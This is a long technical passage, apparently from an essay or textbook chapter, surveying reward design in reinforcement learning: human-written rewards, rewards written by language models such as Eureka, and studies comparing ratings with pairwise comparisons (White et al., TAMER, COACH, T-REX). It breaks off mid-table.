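These advantages matter little if the formula describes the wrong goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards. They recruited 30 participants at four American research universities, more than half of them doctoral students, and gave each an hour to train an agent in a very simple world.

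The world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

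Sixteen of the 30 chose numbers that failed to express the task, meaning that the behaviour that earned the most reward was not the best for staying fed. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1. Being both was worst and got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Under this reward, the best an agent can do is stay at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in this participant's grid. If the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it earns 0.3 on each of nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, and −1 on each of nine steps back. This adds up to 2.7 + 10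 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Most trips earn even less, since the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

The participant had ranked the situations by how good they were, which 83% of the group did at some point. Only 30% remarked that the agent would add up the rewards over time. Booth and colleagues consider this mistake the main cause of the faulty rewards. They also point out that non-experts make it when they give feedback to an agent, so replacing the programmer with a labeller doesn't automatically remove it.

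A second problem was that participants fitted their rewards to whichever learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 whose work allowed a test, 15 had tried and discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. One participant's discarded reward gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training, while the final choice gave about 1,000 with the same algorithm. Trial and error is still the usual method, and 92% of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey said they had designed their latest reward this way.

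The study doesn't show that comparisons would have done better, because it didn't test them. Its single task also had an exact measure of success, a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm that participants could choose was able to learn from this measure alone, yet 97% of participants added something to it. Among 107 rewards that participants had tried and that worked at least in the easy layouts, the plain measure was the best for two of the four algorithms. The study therefore supports simpler hand-written rewards for tasks where success is this easy to define, but a graceful backflip has no such exact measure.

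### Rewards written by language models

A language model can go through far more trial and error than a person has time for. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and asked it to write a reward function in Python. Their system then repeated the following steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards.
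2. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors, and measures how well the policy does the task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The system ran its five-round search five times, so a single task could require up to 400 training runs. The rewards it found did at least as well as those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. When GPT-4 saw only the overall result instead of the summaries, the average score across nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Starting from an expert's reward helped on all the tasks where the researchers tried it, even when that reward was poor. The researchers suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

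The comparison with experts has a weakness, because the search selected its rewards by the same measure of success used in the comparison. Someone also has to supply that measure, which is easy for opening a drawer but for a backflip would require defining in advance what counts as a good one.

Ma and colleagues tested a way around this with a simulated humanoid. A person watched it run and described in words what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people who did not know the project then watched two videos in random order, one of a robot trained on the revised reward and one of a robot trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the robot trained on the revised reward, which ran more slowly but more steadily. The backflip had no such test, though this one also covered only one behaviour. The result also shows that a reward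 written by a machine can still miss elegance if a simple score decides which reward is best.

Later work has mostly tried to make the search more efficient or better informed. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that each revision in Eureka's loop takes thousands of training updates, and has the language model rewrite the robot's control program after every attempt. This adapts faster but achieves less on tasks that benefit from long training. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2025 system called CARD improves the reward code without training a new policy each time. *PROF* (2025) uses a language model to write several rewards for learning from stored recordings, then ranks them and refines the best. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, because rewards for a whole complex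 task tend to become complicated.

Finding the faulty reward term remains difficult. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that in most of these systems, the language model receives information about how training went and must infer which incentive caused a failure.

The results have held up on harder tasks. In *Text2Touch* (2025), language models wrote rewards for a robot hand that turns objects by touch. These rewards consistently beat the human-designed one and used about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code. The survey *Weights or Skills* (2026) reports that Text2Reward, which revises its code in response to human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

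All these programs need variables, such as an object's position, that a simulator supplies but a camera image does not. A 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues found that this requirement limits rewards written as code. Reward models trained on an AI model's comparisons worked best in that study, though they were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Müller and Kudenko (2026) summarise these findings in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* and propose a way to limit the damage from such errors.

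### Combining a written reward with comparisons

Müller and Kudenko keep a very simple hand-written reward, which is 1 for each step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Comparisons only guide the agent on the way there. A vision-language model compares pairs of images, and a neural network learns from its answers to estimate how promising each situation is. If Φ is this estimate, the agent receives an additional reward at each step of

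γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation),

where γ, usually just below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent moves from a situation with an estimate of 0.2 to one with 0.6 and back again. It gains 0.4 and then loses 0.4, so going in circles earns nothing. It has been known since 1999 that extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best, even if the estimates are wrong. Bad comparisons can therefore slow the agent down, but they cannot give it a different goal.

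In the button-pressing test, the model's answers were right only 59% of the time. The agent still learned faster from them than from a detailed hand-written reward, which could lead it to settle for worse behaviour. When the task was opening a door or a drawer, the answers were no better than chance, and the hand-written reward worked better. The method also requires someone to write a reliable test of success, which is easier for opening a door or pressing a button than for moving elegantly.

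*Residual Reward Models* gives comparisons more influence. Its total reward is the sum of a hand-written first guess and a learned correction between −1 and 1, and the correction can change the goal. In tests on two robot-arm tasks with synthetic answers, agents trained only on the first guess succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained with the correction reached 100%. The method still worked when the researchers reversed the sign of the first guess, although on one task it then learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which uses no first guess.

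The written first guess at the reward also helped when some labels were wrong. When the researchers flipped 10% of the synthetic answers, an existing method that learned from comparisons alone succeeded at pressing a button 16% of the time, while the same method with a simple first guess succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% flipped, the success rates were 2% and 46%.

Some of the first guesses came from GPT-5. The researchers gave it the simulator's code, kept one of five answers for each task and did not refine it further. Its rewards worked very well for robot arms but less well for a two-legged walker. For the walker, GPT-5 chose the right quantities (speed, upright posture and height) but added them:

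reward = speed term + 0.5 × posture term + 0.5 × height term.

Each term is at most 1, so the maximum is 2. A robot that stands still at the right height gets almost nothing for speed but the full 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the other terms, half of the maximum. The benchmark's own reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, and gives the same robot only a sixth of the maximum. OpenAI's backflip formula avoids this error too, by multiplying everything by the rotation speed. GPT-5's version also penalised walking faster than the target speed, which the benchmark allows. The learned correction therefore first had to cancel the reward for standing still, and the agent learned more slowly than with a first guess that only rewarded staying upright.

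*CoRe* (2026) likewise adds a learned correction to a written reward, and also has a language model revise the written part. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. Its method turns numeric rewards into comparisons between two possible actions and adjusts the policy directly, so the policy can learn from these and from human comparisons in the same way.

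How often people would disagree with a written reward is harder to establish. *Residual Reward Models* reports that in some comparisons in its window-opening test, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total under the benchmark's formula, even though they could see the totals. The paper attributes this to movements that score well but look clumsy or indirect to a person. It gives an example but not how often this happened. The volunteers may have noticed something the formula lacks, as OpenAI's researchers believed they had with the backflip, or they may have penalised an awkward movement that opened the window perfectly well.

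## Rating single clips against comparing pairs: a study with 20 people

A labeller can grade one clip at a time instead of comparing two. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They give no figures for this, but comparisons don't require labellers to share a grading scale. A strict labeller and a lenient one will give the same clip different grades, but they may still agree on which of two clips is better.

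One argument for ratings is that they can convey more information than comparisons. Choosing "left" or "right" gives at most one bit, while choosing among five grades can give up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A comparison also can't show that both clips are bad. If both robots are lying on their backs, the labeller can only declare a tie, just as they would for two robots that run perfectly. Ratings also halve the amount the labeller has to watch per answer, because each covers one clip instead of two.

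Ratings also produce comparisons. If a labeller sorts 100 clips evenly into five grades, every clip in a higher grade beats every clip in a lower one. Each grade holds 20 clips, so each of the 10 pairs of grades gives 20 × 20 comparisons, or 4,000 in total. Showing the same 100 clips in pairs, with each clip used once, gives only 50. But the 4,000 comparisons are not independent, because a single wrong grade affects dozens of them.

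### Learning from exact scores

Numeric scores may also be harder for a neural network to learn from, even when people give them consistently. Christiano and colleagues tested this with a program that labelled each clip with its exact total hidden reward. They trained the reward model to minimise the squared difference between this total and its prediction, using 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game.

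Comparisons worked much better than exact scores on the robot tasks, even though an exact score contains more information than a comparison. The researchers think this is because the size of the rewards varies so much. Suppose a beginner's clips have totals between −1 and 1, and a skilled agent's are about 100. Predicting 90 instead of 100 adds 10² = 100 to the loss, while predicting −1 instead of 1 adds only 2² = 4. Training therefore concentrates on small relative errors in the large totals and neglects the distinctions that a beginner needs. With comparisons, the model only has to get the differences between clips roughly right, on whatever scale is easiest to fit.

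On Atari, the team reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed the problem of scale. Comparisons and scores then gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better. Reducing rewards this way would not suit the robot tasks, where their relative size matters.

This test shows that fitting a reward model directly to scores can work badly even when the scores are perfect. A method for ratings therefore needs a better way to use them. The test doesn't show how well people rate, since its scores contained no errors.

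### Turning grades into a reward

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat grades as ordered categories. Their reward model adds up the predicted rewards in a clip, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives later steps slightly less weight. The method rescales these sums so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Let x be a clip's rescaled sum. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, B₂ and so on, up to 1, divide the scale into one range per grade. Counting the grades from 0, the predicted probability that the labeller chooses grade i is

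P(i) = exp(−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(x − Bⱼ)(x − Bⱼ₊₁)),

where the sum runs over all grades and k is a setting for how noisy the labels are. The product (x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only if x lies between the two boundaries, so the grade whose range contains x gets the highest probability.

For example, take five grades of equal width, k = 30 and a clip with x = 0.5:

| Grade | Range | Product | exp(−30 × product) | Probability |
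|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 0 to 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Bad | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| OK | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.01 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| Good | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Very good | 0.8 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

At x = 0.6, on the boundary between "OK" and "good", the two grades each have a probability of 0.46. A higher k makes the model more confident. With k = 100, the middle grade in the table would have a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.62.

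The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's answer. In the example, it is 0.48 if the labeller chooses "OK", 1.68 for "good" and 5.28 for "very good". Training changes the predicted rewards to reduce this loss.

The method sets the boundaries between grades according to how many clips the labeller gives each grade. If someone gives the lowest grade to 30 of 100 clips, the method places the first boundary halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted sums. It can therefore adapt to a strict or lenient labeller, provided that each reward model learns from only one person. If a model learns from several people's pooled grades, their different standards still conflict.

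With only two grades, "bad" and "good", and a boundary B between them, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − B))).

This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, with the boundary in place of the second clip. Calling a clip good is equivalent to preferring it to an imaginary clip on the boundary.

In this method, ratings leave the same constant undetermined as comparisons do, even though they describe a clip's quality in absolute terms, because the rescaling removes any such constant when the clips are equally long. When a labeller calls two clips bad, the method uses only the fact that they belong below the clips with better grades.

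### Thirty minutes with each method

White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots. Seven trained the cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot, and six trained the hopper to do the backflip. Each person used both methods on the same robot, in random order, for 30 minutes each with a ten-minute break between sessions. They first saw examples of good and bad behaviour. In one session, they rated single clips of one to two seconds as good or bad, and in the other they compared pairs of such clips. The agents learned during the session and then continued without the person until they had practised for 4 million steps.

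People gave ratings faster than comparisons:

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per answer | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Answers in 30 minutes | about 420 | about 260 |
| Clips judged per minute | 14.0 | 17.4 |

A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating overall, and more than twice as long on the cheetah. The researchers attribute the cheetah gap mainly to pairs that looked very similar. But each comparison covers two clips, so overall people judged more clips per minute when comparing. Whether time per answer or clips per minute matters more depends on how much the reward model learns from each answer.

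On average, the agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons for the cheetah, and at least as well for the swimmer. They also improved quickly early on. One of the researchers tested both methods on these two robots as an expert user and got better results with ratings, in a single run each. The benchmark's reward is no use for measuring the backflip, so the researchers watched videos of the best agents. Both methods produced a backflip, and the one learned from ratings was closer to what they had in mind.

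In the questionnaires, participants found comparing clips more demanding and difficult than rating them, and said comparing made them feel more insecure and discouraged. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

### What the study can support

The study gives reasonable evidence that non-experts find it quicker and less tiresome to call a clip good or bad than to choose between two clips. The same people tried both methods in random order, and the difference in speed appeared on all three robots. The evidence about the resulting agents is weaker.

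With seven people per robot, one person can change the average a lot. One participant's ratings produced a cheetah agent with a final reward below −10, while every other agent in the cheetah and swimmer tests, under either method, ended above zero, usually above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the task, and present a second analysis with only the three best users, in which agents trained from ratings consistently did better on both robots.

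Averaging over only three of the seven people, chosen by their results, favours whichever method fails more often, because it removes the failures. The participant whose rating agent failed also trained a cheetah by comparisons, and that agent ended with a positive reward. If a misunderstanding of the task caused the failure, it must have affected only the rating session. One failure isn't enough to call ratings risky, but the average isn't evidence that they are better either.

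The study did not test the main argument for ratings, that they carry more information. With two grades, a rating carries at most one bit, the same as a comparison, and it carries less when most clips deserve the same grade. If 90% of an agent's clips are good, the expected information in a rating falls to at most 0.47 bits, or 6.6 bits per minute at the participants' pace, while comparisons could provide up to 8.7 bits per minute. White and colleagues name this imbalance as a limitation and note that their method doesn't try to distinguish between clips with the same grade. They propose starting with ratings, to get a rough idea of the goal quickly, and refining the reward with comparisons later.

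More grades might help, but it is unclear how many. When one of the researchers trained the cheetah with two to eight grades, three to seven worked better than two or eight. In tests with a synthetic labeller, five or six grades beat comparisons on a two-legged walking robot. On a four-legged one, two or three grades beat comparisons, but more grades made the results worse, perhaps because the program spaced its grades evenly along the range of possible rewards. The study with 20 people therefore probably did not use the best number of grades. It also leaves open whether non-experts would be as quick and consistent with five grades as with two.

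### Scoring the agent while it acts

Before anyone rated recorded clips for this purpose, people scored agents live. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method in which a person watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. A model learns to predict these signals from the situation and the action, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. If the person presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

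Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, this one doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already considered an action's consequences before approving of it. In Tetris, for example, the trainer can object at once to a badly placed piece, even if it causes no trouble until many pieces later.

When an agent acts several times a second, a person's feedback on an action arrives after the agent has taken further actions. TAMER therefore spreads the credit over recent steps according to how long people take to react. For a car that has to climb a hill, Knox and Stone assumed a delay of between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. If a key press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it, which ran from 0.3 to 0.15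 seconds before the key press, gets 25%, because it covers only 0.1 of the 0.4 seconds of possible delay. The two steps before that get 37.5% each.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained the car, and at least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had their agents clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. A learning program without a human trainer had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Live scoring thus helped agents improve quickly at first but didn't bring them to the highest final level. It also requires a person to be present while the agent learns, so it suits only tasks that take little practice.

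Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online workers had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50, the harshest punishment, to 50, the highest praise.

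The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, one group saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that avoided them by a detour, and a third saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers then compared the scores for the first step of this round:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
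|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step if the dog had been bad before and punished it if the dog had been alright or good, with no clear difference between those last two cases.

A reward function can't represent such answers, because it gives the same number to the same step regardless of what the agent did earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues propose reading the score as the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore skips the reward model and uses each score directly to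 make the action more or less likely.

The researchers showed the practical difference on a small wheeled robot. With TAMER, the trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove off. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so the model had lowered its estimate for staying still. With COACH, any reward for an action makes that action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer in all these tests was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked.

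*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) presented *Deep COACH*, which extended the method to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft. However, reading every score as an advantage also assumes something about what people mean. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues considered trainers who score rewards, advantages or agreement with the desired policy. They found that COACH could perform below the optimum with all three, and proved that a modified version converges for each.

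If standards rise in the same way when people rate recorded clips, an early "good" and a late "good" mean different things, and a reward model trained on both receives contradictory labels. Comparisons are less affected because a labeller whose standard has risen equally for both clips still prefers the same one. The change cancels out, as the added constant does. The dog experiment concerned single steps in live training, so it doesn't show how far the grades of clips would drift. White and colleagues list inconsistent ratings, including those caused by fatigue, as an open problem.

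### When scoring beats comparing

Researchers can test without robots whether people answer more accurately when they score or when they compare. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, 100 per task. Each worker either gave every item a number or chose the higher of two items. To make the two kinds of answer comparable, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two successive items had the higher number.

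Workers made fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in every task. Six of the tasks appear below. In the seventh, judging the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% for comparing and 18% for scoring. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, the error rate is how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per score |
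|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 50 | 34 |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 11 | 9 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 13 | 13 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 11 | 19 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 36 | 66 |

Shah and colleagues report that comparing was also faster, but they timed whole tasks, and the comparison version had half as many questions. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reuses the data, and its answer counts imply that a worker who compared the ten taglines answered five questions. The last two columns therefore give the median time for the task divided by the number of answers. Per answer, comparing was still much faster where scoring meant counting errors or estimating miles, but scoring was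 faster for taglines and search results, where workers gave an opinion. These two opinion tasks are the most like judging a robot's movements, and their timings agree with the speeds that White and colleagues measured. Apart from judging ages, they are also the tasks where comparing improved consistency by the fewest percentage points.

The lower error rates for comparisons suggest that people compare clips in a way that avoids part of the error in scoring. If they compared clips by silently scoring each one, their comparisons could not be more accurate than their scores.

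An individual comparison still carries less information than a score, so fewer errors don't automatically make comparisons the better choice. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically. Suppose each score equals an item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If people give n scores, spread evenly over d items, the best achievable mean squared error per item is

dσ² / n.

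With 100 scores for 10 items and σ = 2, for example, each item gets ten scores and the error is 4 / 10 = 0.4. For comparisons, the researchers used Thurstone's model and found that the error also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. More labels therefore improve both methods at the same rate, so which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the number of labels.

The theorem doesn't say how much less noisy comparisons have to be. Its limits for the comparison error are

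0.0008κ × dσ² / n and (5 / κ²) × dσ² / n,

where σ is now the noise in a comparison and κ is a number of at most 0.25 that gets smaller as the items lie further apart relative to the noise. The upper limit is thus at least 400,000 times the lower one. The dependence on κ reflects a real weakness of comparisons, though. If people always prefer one item to another, their answers show which is better but not by how much.

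The researchers advise collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known values and measuring the noise in each. They tried both methods on three of their tasks, each time estimating the true values from the answers of five workers. Comparisons gave much better estimates of the distances between cities, with a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33 for scores. They were somewhat better for piano notes, although the results varied widely, and scores were very slightly better for spelling mistakes. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. Order matters in reward learning because the policy that maximises the reward depends on which behaviour ranks highest, but the sizes of the differences in reward also matter when the agent has to weigh one risk against another.

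### If ratings are biased

Random noise averages out over many labels, but a systematic distortion of the scale does not. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, examine what happens when an algorithm treats distorted ratings as the true reward. In the simple setting they study, an agent makes one choice per situation, and that choice doesn't affect later situations.

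In the paper's main example, true values lie between 0 and 1, and people's average rating is the square of the true value. Actions worth 0.9 and 0.8 get average ratings of 0.81 and 0.64, so the gap widens from 0.1 to 0.17. Actions worth 0.2 and 0.1 get 0.04 and 0.01, so the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03. The order stays correct, so with unlimited data the agent would still find the best action. But where the gap shrinks, it takes many more ratings to tell two actions apart.

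In the worst case, the agent's shortfall from the best possible result then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings, so halving it takes 16 times as many ratings. With comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes only 4 times as many comparisons. If the ratings also contain occasional large errors and cover some actions only rarely, a standard cautious algorithm may never find the best action.

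This looks like a clear advantage for comparisons, but it assumes that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with people who compare according to the same distorted values. For a choice between two actions, they proved that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ²,

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. If σ is 1, comparisons need more than four times as many answers. Ratings have the advantage whenever σ² is 4 or less, which is a lot of noise on a scale from 0 to 1.

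The test behind that result is not quite fair either. Values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so even when people compare the best possible action with the worst, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they will choose the better one only 73% of the time. Real labellers may be much more reliable on such an easy pair.

Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons probably succeed in practice because people are less biased when they compare than when they rate. They show mathematically that such a difference in bias could explain the success, but they did not measure anyone's bias. Settling the question requires experiments like those of Shah and colleagues, preferably with clips of robots.

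### Ratings among other kinds of feedback

Recent simulations give little support to the idea that comparisons are generally better. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, had a program generate six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and simulated traffic:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations of expert behaviour
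- corrections, meaning improved versions of a clip
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, usually with 10,000 labels, and then trained agents on it. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons in every environment. Descriptions and group comparisons generally did best, although they would be hard to collect from people. When the researchers added errors, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons became clearly less accurate, while those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy.

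These tests used the ratings as direct numeric targets, an approach that had failed on robots in 2017. A fixed scale from 1 to 10 may have avoided the huge differences in size that caused trouble then. The scale also sets the added constant, but only by convention. Even the worst clip has a target of 1, so the model learns to give it a positive total. A scale from −5 to 5 would express the same opinions with a different constant, and neither scale shows where the labeller's own zero lies.

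The study also found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of the resulting agent's performance. This complicates any argument based only on label accuracy, including one based on Shah and colleagues' error rates. Because a program supplied all the feedback, with simple random errors, the results don't show which kind of feedback people give best.

### Using only the order of the grades

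Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, combine the two approaches. People rate single clips, but the reward model learns only from the order of the grades. In their method, R4, each training step works as follows:

1. The program picks one clip from each grade.
2. The reward model predicts a total for each of these clips.
3. The program ranks the clips by their predicted totals, counting from 0 for the lowest.
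4. It compares each clip's rank with its grade and adjusts the reward model to reduce the mean squared difference.

Suppose three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, but their predicted totals rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 0.67. It would be zero if the predicted order were correct.

A small change in a predicted total usually doesn't change ordinary ranks, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the model. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually. In Kharyal and colleagues' example, predicted totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. If the first total rose slightly, its soft rank could rise too, even while the total was still well below the third.

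R4 needs no boundaries between grades. Kharyal and colleagues also object that White and colleagues' formula pulls all clips with the same grade towards the middle of that grade's range, although some "good" clips are better than others. The formula does this only for grades between the lowest and the highest. In the example with five grades, the probability of "very bad" is 0.76 in the middle of its range and 0.92 at the bottom, so the formula pushes the worst clips towards 0. With only two grades, as in the study with 20 people, there are no grades in between, and the formula pushes clips towards the two ends of the scale.

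Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with exact ranks, R4's loss is smallest for precisely the reward functions that put all clips with different grades in the right order. No other loss could narrow the choice further without extra assumptions. The result also means that R4 learns nothing about the added constant. The proof assumes that the person's standard never changes and that they never make a mistake, but the dog trainers did not behave this way.

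In tests with a synthetic labeller on six simulated robot tasks, R4 learned faster on three tasks than White and colleagues' method and three methods that compare pairs, including PEBBLE. It reached higher final performance on four. All methods got the same number of labels, so the methods that compare pairs had twice as many clips to learn from. However, R4 also had its own way of choosing clips, asked for more labels early on, and changed its grades during training. The researchers removed the first two of these features on three tasks, and R4 did about as well on two of those tasks.

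Eight people then rated clips of a reaching arm, a hopper or both, giving 100 ratings per robot. Each person chose how many grades to use, from 4 to 12, and some used a grade only once. They often gave different grades to clips with nearly the same benchmark reward. Even so, agents trained with R4 on their ratings learned faster and performed better in the end than agents trained with White and colleagues' method. R4 worked almost as well with these ratings as with synthetic ones. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them compared pairs of clips, so the study doesn't show that people should rate clips rather than compare them.

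Such tests with people remain uncommon. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the algorithms for learning from comparisons published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with anyone other than their authors. They also describe a compromise from 2021, in which people compare two clips and say how strongly they prefer one. This worked better than plain comparisons and needs no absolute scale, but a labeller who thinks both clips are bad still cannot say so.

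## Ranking a fixed set of recordings before training starts

The 2017 labellers judged new clips throughout the agent's training. People would have less work if they ranked a few recordings once and the agent then trained alone on the resulting reward model. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, using a method called T-REX. All their recordings showed mediocre or bad behaviour, yet the trained agents usually outperformed the best recording.

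T-REX works as follows:

1. Somebody ranks a small set of recordings, such as 12 whole games, from worst to best.
2. Software draws thousands of pairs of clips from different recordings and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as the better one.
3. A neural network learns to predict these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent practises on the learned reward without any further human input.

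Many of the labels in step 2 are wrong, because a good game can contain two bad seconds, but the errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. On most Atari games, the clip from the better game also started at the same point or later in its game than the other clip, which teaches the network to reward progress. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues had told their labellers to ignore whether an agent had already reached a later level.

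### How a reward can go beyond its data

Suppose three recordings show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and a labeller ranks the faster ones higher. An agent that copies the best recording will run at 3 metres per second. A reward model trained on the ranking has to give a higher total reward to faster recordings, and the simplest reward that does so is speed itself. Under this reward, running at 6 metres per second earns twice as much as the best recording, so the agent has a reason to run faster than anything the labeller saw.

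The ranking doesn't guarantee that the learned reward keeps rising above 3 metres per second. A reward that peaks there and then falls would fit the three recordings equally well, so the outcome depends on how the network behaves outside its data. The networks that Brown and colleagues used for robots compute piecewise linear functions, which continue in a straight line beyond the last bend. This helps if the trend in the recordings is the one the labeller cares about.

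A ranking also rules out some rewards that demonstrations allow. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer a reward from demonstrations, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to the best possible. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because it makes all behaviour equally good. A single ranked pair excludes it, since one recording must receive more reward than the other.

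Brown and colleagues tested whether the reward models extrapolated by applying them to recordings much better than any in the ranking. On five of the eight Atari games, the predicted totals followed the true scores well. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which had never happened in the ranked recordings.

### Results on robots and Atari games

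The robot recordings came from an agent at successive points in its training on the true reward. The researchers kept only the worst recordings and ranked them by true reward. The robots had to run as far as possible in a fixed time, and the table gives the distance in the simulator's units.

| Robot | Recordings | Best recording | Agent trained on the ranking | Agent trained on the true reward |
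|---|---|---|---|---|
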